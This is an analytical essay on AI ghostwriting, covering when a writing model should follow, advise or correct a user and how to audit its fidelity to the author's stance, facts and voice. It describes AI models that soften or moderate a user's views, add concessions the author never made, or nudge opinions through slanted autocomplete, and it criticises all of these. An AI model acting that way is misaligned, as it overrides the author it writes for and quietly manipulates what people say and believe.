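Consent means less when people barely look at what they approve. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) refers to AI-written papers merely "nodded-through" by the person who requested them. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) raises a similar concern, that fluent suggestions are easy to adopt and can weaken writers' sense that a text is theirs. A model can make approval more meaningful by marking changes in stance separately from spelling corrections. Choosing a general setting such as "make my posts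 friendlier" is weaker consent, because the user agrees before knowing how it will change a particular sentence.

The user also can't consent for anyone else. In Argyle's study, participants rated whether they felt heard and understood by their partner, but GPT-3 had suggested some of the partner's phrases, and the participants might have minded that. And if a letter makes a false accusation, the sender's approval doesn't protect the person accused.

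### Values, facts, harm and taste

A model can object to a request because it conflicts with certain values, contains a factual error, would harm a third party, or offends its taste in writing. Each position treats these objections differently:

| Objection | Instrument | Adviser | Shared responsibility | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Argue the user's side | Argue it, and mention objections to the user | Argue it, unless the aim is to harm people | Soften it or add the other side |
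| Factual error | Write what the user asks | Explain the error, then let the user decide | Insist on a correction or omit the claim | Correct it in the text |
| Harm to a third party | Leave it to the user and the law | Warn the user | Decline if the harm is serious | Remove the harmful part |
| Taste | Follow the user | Make a suggestion at most | Follow the user | Make it politer |

Suppose a shopkeeper wants an opinion article calling for free parking in the town centre, which the model thinks is a mistake because it would increase traffic. Much of their disagreement is about values, since the shopkeeper cares more about customers than congestion. The model should write the article and could separately mention that readers will probably ask about traffic. If it moderated the article instead, it would add a concession the shopkeeper never made. Someone who thinks the model shares responsibility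 for the article has little reason to object, because arguing for a debatable policy wrongs nobody.

Suppose the customer with the leaking washing machine wants to write that the engineer never tested the repair, but has also pasted in a job sheet that records a test and has the customer's signature beneath it. If this is an honest mistake, even an instrument should point it out, because that helps the customer say what they mean. If the customer remembers signing but wants the accusation anyway, an adviser would warn them and then write it. A model that shares responsibility would leave out that sentence and write the rest, which seems better, since the accusation could damage the engineer and the complaint about the leak doesn't need it.

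A job application is supposed to be flattering, so some exaggeration is a matter of taste. An applicant who helped run a team for eight months can reasonably ask for confident wording. But if the applicant asks for "five years of management experience," a model that complies would misstate what the applicant believes. An honest candidate could also lose the job as a result. The model should decline to include the false figure and make the most of the eight months. One of the American speechwriters described the goal as helping speakers present "their best version of themselves" without turning them into someone they're not.

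The user of a ghostwriting model should decide on taste and values. The model should speak up about facts and refuse to write claims that would seriously harm someone else. Moderation is useful when the user asks for it.

### When the user has no view yet

Fidelity is hardest when a parent who has just received the school board's invitation to comment writes, "Please do a comment on the merger for me. I haven't really thought about it." Unlike the shopkeeper and the customer, the parent has no view for the text to match, so the model would be inventing one whether it argued for the merger, argued against it, or wrote a balanced comment.

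None of the four positions solves this. A model acting as an instrument has no view to express, one acting as an adviser has no opinion to question, and one that refuses leaves the parent without help. A moderator would probably produce the balanced comment. The parent's approval is also weak evidence, because the draft may be the first argument about the merger they have read. They would be endorsing the draft afterwards, in Ludwig's sense, without having intended any of it.

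A model could try to predict the parent's view from past conversations, much as the Habermas Machine predicted how people would rank statements. But those people had already written down an opinion. Palomo Hernández criticises the system for treating preferences as something people bring to a discussion, when discussion should help to form them. This criticism applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, since some participants did change their minds, but it applies fully to a model that guesses what an undecided parent would think and writes it down for them.

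It is usually best for the model to start by asking questions. "What would change for your family if the schools merged?" lets the parent choose the subject, and the answer might be the bus ride, a friend's school place or nothing at all. Wording matters, because "How worried are you about the longer journey?" already suggests an answer. But answering questions takes effort, and people often turn to a chatbot to avoid this kind of thinking, so they may abandon it after several questions.

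Offering several positions is quicker, and it helps a parent who doesn't know the arguments, but it also limits the choice to the positions the model generates. People judge a finished sentence more easily than they compose one, as Bhat's interviews showed, so the parent may pick whichever draft reads best. Short lists of reasons for and against would be safer than polished comments, especially with a note that the parent can reject them all.

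Leaving gaps puts the fewest of the model's opinions into the text. The model could write, "I support / oppose / am unsure about the merger because ___", and format the rest of the comment. This keeps the model from inventing a stance but doesn't help the parent reach one. Gaps work better for missing details, such as the length of the current bus journey, than for a missing opinion.

The model could combine these methods by asking one or two open questions, listing arguments if the parent wants them, and leaving a gap wherever the answers don't settle what the comment should say. It could also ask the parent to write a few rough lines before it shows any text of its own, a step borrowed from the Habermas Machine experiments. If the parent still has no opinion, a faithful comment could consist of questions to the board about how long the new bus journey would be and which classes would move.

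## How to measure fidelity to the author

Each part of fidelity needs its own test, because one overall score would hide the different ways a text can be unfaithful to its author. Suppose a model has written the parent's comment on the school merger. The comment might take the parent's side but invent a reason for it, or get every fact right in a voice the neighbours wouldn't recognise. The parent might approve it and then disown it a week later, or go on approving it only because reading it changed their mind.

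| Part of fidelity | Measure | Comparison | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Scores from raters or a classifier | The author's draft, or a survey answer if there is no draft | A change of style can look like a change of side |
| Factual content | Claims kept, lost and added | The author's draft or notes | A similarity score can miss one reversed claim |
| Voice | Similarity to the author's other writing | Texts by the same author and texts by strangers | Copied sentences and shared topics raise the score |
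| Later endorsement | The author's rating some days afterwards | The author's rating of their own unaided text | People approve fluent text that has lost their voice |
| Change in held view | Survey answers before and after | The same change among people who wrote alone | Opinions also drift without any AI |

### Why an average shift is not enough

This example uses four posts and three imaginary editors. Stances are scored from 0 (firm opposition) to 1 (firm support), and all the scores are invented.

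| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Average shift | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Editor A | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Editor B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Editor C | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.5 |

The slope is how much the edited score rises for each one-point rise in the original score, which is what *m* stood for in the linear edit formula for social media posts. Because these invented scores lie on straight lines, the two end posts are enough to calculate it. For editor A:

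slope = (0.65 − 0.35) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5

Editors A and C both have an average change of zero, but A halves the distance between every pair of posts, which is softening, and C increases those distances by half, which is amplification. The average detects only editor B's directional bias, which B's slope of 1 would not show.

Errors that follow no pattern may not show up in either number. An editor that returned 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 would have an average shift of 0 and a slope of 1, even though it moved every post by 0.1. An audit should also report the average size of the shifts, regardless of direction, and the share of texts that changed sides.

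Opposite errors cancel out in real data too. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) compared labels from three small open models with people's labels for the same tweets. One model, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, the same share as people had, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

The slope has a weakness of its own, because random scoring errors can imitate softening, as they may have done with the climate tweets. If the errors before and after editing are unrelated, a perfectly faithful editor would show a slope of

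variance of true stances / (variance of true stances + variance of errors)

The four posts have a variance of 0.05. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance would be 0.01 and the slope would be 0.05 / 0.06 = 0.83, so the faithful editor would appear to soften. To separate this from real softening, researchers can score people's own revisions the same way and check whether the model's slope is lower than the slope for those revisions.

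### What stance classifiers get wrong

A classifier's labels may depend on how simply a text is written, as well as on its tone. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025), language models incorrectly associated simple writing with support for legal marijuana. AI revision tends to make words longer, so a supporter's polished post could score as less supportive even if its argument stayed the same. However, complexity made little difference to the labels on abortion, and the study tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

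Models used as judges can also lean towards neutral. In Kotte's test, people had labelled 67.5% of the abortion tweets as opposed to abortion. With a plain instruction, the three models labelled only 27.9% to 43.9% as opposed, and many of the rest as neutral. A judge like this would often miss when an editor softens a text, because it already labels many firm originals as neutral.

Larger models classify stance better, but not necessarily when the task is to detect that an AI has softened an author's view. *IssueBench* (2025), a test of slant in AI writing assistance, tried 13 models as stance classifiers on a five-step scale. The best scored 0.77 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and almost never confused support with opposition. Most of its mistakes must therefore have been between nearby steps, such as "pro" and "mostly pro", and softening a view also moves it between nearby steps.

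*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score of three model judges with the average of three human raters on 100 answers. The correlation was 0.63, so the judges' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ones. The researchers had picked a difficult set, on which the models agreed least. Scores of this quality can show a trend across hundreds of letters but are a poor basis for deciding whether one letter is faithful.

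### Checking content claim by claim

Two studies used the same sentence-embedding model, MiniLM, but reached opposite conclusions about whether rewriting preserves meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that it changed the meaning of student essays, because the revised essays moved in a common direction, into a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays. Van Nuenen took the high similarity between stories and their rewrites as evidence that meaning was preserved.

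Embeddings cannot settle whether a rewrite changed the author's meaning, because they respond to style as well as meaning. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) found traces of Proust's and Céline's styles in the embeddings of texts that models had rewritten to imitate those writers. In van Nuenen's data, stories whose style changed more also had slightly lower similarity scores (a correlation of −0.26). Heavier rewriting may have lost more content, or the scores may partly reflect style. Some of the shift that the student essays had in common may likewise reflect more formal writing. The reversed conclusions that Abdulhai's team quoted are better evidence of changed meaning than the embedding distances are.

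A list of claims is slower to make but easier to interpret. Suppose the parent's notes contain five claims, and the model's comment contains eight, four of which come from the notes:

claims kept = 4 / 5 = 80%

claims added = 4 / 8 = 50%

A reversed claim counts as one lost and one added. These percentages weight every claim equally, so losing a conclusion counts the same as losing a minor detail. Authors should therefore mark the claims they consider essential.

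AI drafts can get facts wrong even when the user supplies them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people listed details for texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned each list into a draft for them to edit. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. One person replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call".

### How well models imitate ordinary people

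Researchers measure voice with authorship models, which learn to give similar numbers to texts by the same person. A similarity score means little until it is compared with both how similar an author's texts are to one another and how similar they are to a stranger's.

voice score = (similarity to the author − similarity between strangers) / (the author's similarity to themselves − similarity between strangers)

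A score of 1 means the text matches as well as the author's own writing does, and 0 means it matches no better than a stranger's writing does.

For *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), a small open model, Qwen 3, imitated 50 bloggers. Different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.626, and posts by the same blogger 0.756. The best method, which gave the model five sample posts, reached 0.508:

(0.508 − 0.626) / (0.756 − 0.626) = −0.91

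The imitations therefore resembled their target bloggers less than other bloggers' posts did. They were still slightly closer to their targets than to other bloggers, so the samples had some effect, but the model's own style had a larger one.

Stronger models also struggle to imitate individual authors. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models on the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent styles from a pool of 2,144. Each model received three of a reviewer's texts and wrote a new review of a different kind of product. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews were close enough to pass as the same author's 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

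Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, the researchers found 743 exact sentence matches between its reviews and the samples, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". With the other prompt, which included a strong instruction not to copy, they still found 690. They found only 58 between the two halves of the reviewers' own work. Any test of voice therefore needs to check for reused sentences. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates will date quickly.

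Measured fidelity also depends on the kind of text. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on imitating 400 journalists, office workers, forum users and bloggers, using five writing samples from each person and a content summary. A program that judges whether two texts share an author accepted 95–97% of the imitation news articles and emails, 50–66% of the forum posts, and only 17–21% of the blog posts.

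The figures for news look better than they are, because the program also accepted 93–94% of the articles that models wrote without seeing any samples. It was probably responding to the subject or the conventions of news writing. Embeddings of meaning and measures of style each respond to both meaning and style. An audit can reduce this problem by comparing the text with the author's writing on other subjects.

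Using a language model to judge voice is riskier still. The judge in Sawant's study listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked new posts for them. Imitations based on an AI-written style profile had 54% of the traits, compared with 43% for the bloggers' real posts. The test was not a valid measure of authenticity because one model had written the profile and another had listed the traits by the same method, so posts scored well for following a description. The judge was also inconsistent. When it listed the same blogger's traits again, the lists overlapped by only about a fifth.

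Training a model further on one person's writing can work much better than giving it a few samples, though few people who want help with a letter have a body of work to train it on. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate degrees in creative writing preferred AI text to experts' imitations for its fidelity to an author's style only after researchers trained ChatGPT on that author's complete works.

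### When the author approves

The heavy chatbot users in the money and happiness trial were as satisfied with their essays as everyone else, although they felt the essays were not in their own voice. The gap Baumler and colleagues found is more puzzling because their participants thought the voice was right.

Editing the AI drafts brought them closer to participants' unaided writing (effect size 0.55), but the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own (1.43). Even so, participants rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as texts they had written alone. The correlation between their ratings and the measured similarity was only 0.24.

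The writers may have missed traces of the AI's style, or the authorship model may have counted habits that they did not consider part of their voice. The comparison also exaggerates the gap somewhat because the unaided texts were written for different tasks, and one person's eulogy and apology will differ even without AI. An audit should report both the author's judgment and the authorship model's result, because the author is the better judge of what they want to sign, while the model may be closer to what a forensic expert would notice.

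People asked right after finishing a task may approve the text out of relief. It would be better to ask them again a week later, showing them the edited text and their own version without labels. Researchers should also ask before anyone has replied to the text, so that a bad reception cannot cause the regret, as it may have in the Claude conversations.

### Opinions that change anyway

Later endorsement can also be high because the text changed the author's mind. Detecting this requires survey answers before and after, from people who wrote with AI and people who wrote alone:

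effect of AI = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, alone)

If support for the merger rises from 4.0 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale among parents with a model, and from 4.0 to 4.1 among those without one, the model's effect is 0.5 points.

People's answers to the same question can change within weeks. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and asked them again two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. A letter may therefore be faithful to its author even if it contradicts what the author said in a survey two weeks earlier.

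### Predicting a person's opinions

Park and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each participant, a language model that answers questions as that person would. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. Twins given only demographic details such as age and party matched 60.4% of people's answers, hardly better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). With a two-hour interview and the person's other survey answers, they matched 72.8%.

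Dividing 72.8 by people's own consistency of 79.5 gives 92%, which sounds nearly perfect. But always choosing the commonest answer would score 75% by the same method, without knowing anything about the person. A fairer measure is how much of the distance between that guess and people's own consistency the twins covered:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

The twins achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement on survey questions. Giving them the interviews and surveys, rather than demographics alone, did not improve their predictions of how people would behave in economic games.

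Digital twins seem less accurate on unfamiliar questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced twins of more than 2,000 Americans, each based on over 500 of the person's answers. Their accuracy on questions held back from the same survey was 71.7%, about 88% of people's consistency with their own answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

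The average correlation between twins' and people's answers to the same question was only about 0.20. Twins can therefore get a group's average roughly right without identifying who in the group disagrees. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling such predictions among the participants would leave the average unchanged.

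A question about merging two local schools is probably more like those in the new studies than those in the General Social Survey. If a model filled the gaps in a parent's comment with its best prediction, it might write what parents of that age, income and party usually think. That prediction could help the model choose which questions to ask, but the parent's answer to one direct question would be much better evidence of their view.

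### A feasible audit

An audit could combine these measures in one experiment. Two weeks before the writing session, participants would answer a survey about several local issues, with "no opinion" as an option, and provide a few pieces of their writing on other subjects. At the session, everyone would write a rough comment on one issue. Auditors would then randomly assign each participant to revise it alone or with the AI tool.

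The researchers could also run the unaided group's first drafts through the tool without showing the participants the results. Each draft would then have a human and an AI revision to compare. Raters who did not know which was which would score the stance of a sample. The researchers would use a classifier for the rest only if it agreed with the raters on both the original and the edited texts. The researchers would also list the claims, calculate the voice scores and check for copied sentences. A week later, participants would rate the texts again and repeat the survey.

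The number of participants depends mostly on the change in held views, which is the hardest part to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual significance threshold, each group needs about

2 × (2.8 / *d*)²

people. The slanted autocomplete in the 2023 experiment changed opinions by about 0.2, which would require 392 people per group. Asking for opinions beforehand reduces this by a factor of 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. Park and colleagues found a two-week correlation of 0.76 on questions with ordered answers, which would bring the number down to about 166. Stance is cheaper to test. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, 125 edited drafts are enough to detect an average shift of 0.05.

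The drafts should cover strong and mild opinions on both sides, since the slope can't be estimated from four authors who all firmly support the same position. People with no opinion should be analyzed separately, by counting how often the tool's text gives them one. A company could publish the five results side by side and repeat the audit whenever it changed the model. If the results were averaged into one grade, a high score for matching the author's punctuation could offset a low score for changing the author's conclusion.

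### Remedies to test

The same experiment could compare different versions of a tool, including one that uses samples of the author's writing. In the study by Wang, Tripto and colleagues, an attribution program ranked the right author among its top five candidates for 29% of the emails GPT-4o wrote without samples. With five samples, the figure rose to 60%. For blog posts, it rose from 17% to 39%. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made imitation worse, perhaps because they showed less of the author's range. A handful of varied samples therefore seems best. The tool should also check for sentences copied from the samples, since these might carry over an old claim or an outdated opinion.

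Marking the model's changes addresses stance and facts more directly. A marked edit would have shown the student that the model had changed "a hindrance" to a hindrance "in the near term". Warnings about a biased assistant did not protect people in the autocomplete experiments, but a mark next to one altered claim gives the writer something specific to undo. Marking works less well when the model rewrites every sentence, because the whole page is then marked. Baumler and colleagues suggest also pointing out leftover traces of the model's style, but worry that this could tell people how they ought to sound.

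Asking the author questions before drafting gives the model more of the author's content. Participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues listed details, but they still had to correct facts and could not fully remove the model's style. The questions should therefore ask for an opinion and the reasons behind it, and the draft should keep the wording of the answers where possible. Röttger and colleagues similarly found less distortion when the model received a writer's full paragraph. Writers may welcome this kind of help. Baumler and colleagues cite research by Reza and others in which people who cared about their style accepted AI help with planning but resisted help with wording.

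If suggestions appeared only on request, writers would keep the pauses that Bhat's interviewees said automatic suggestions had taken over. In the money and happiness trial, 12 of the 55 people with a chatbot refused to let it generate any of their essay, but because they chose this themselves, the trial cannot show whether refusing protected their voice. An audit could settle this by giving everyone the same model and randomly assigning half of them a version that makes suggestions only when they press a button. Requested suggestions could still be slanted, so the researchers would also need to measure the stance of the final texts.
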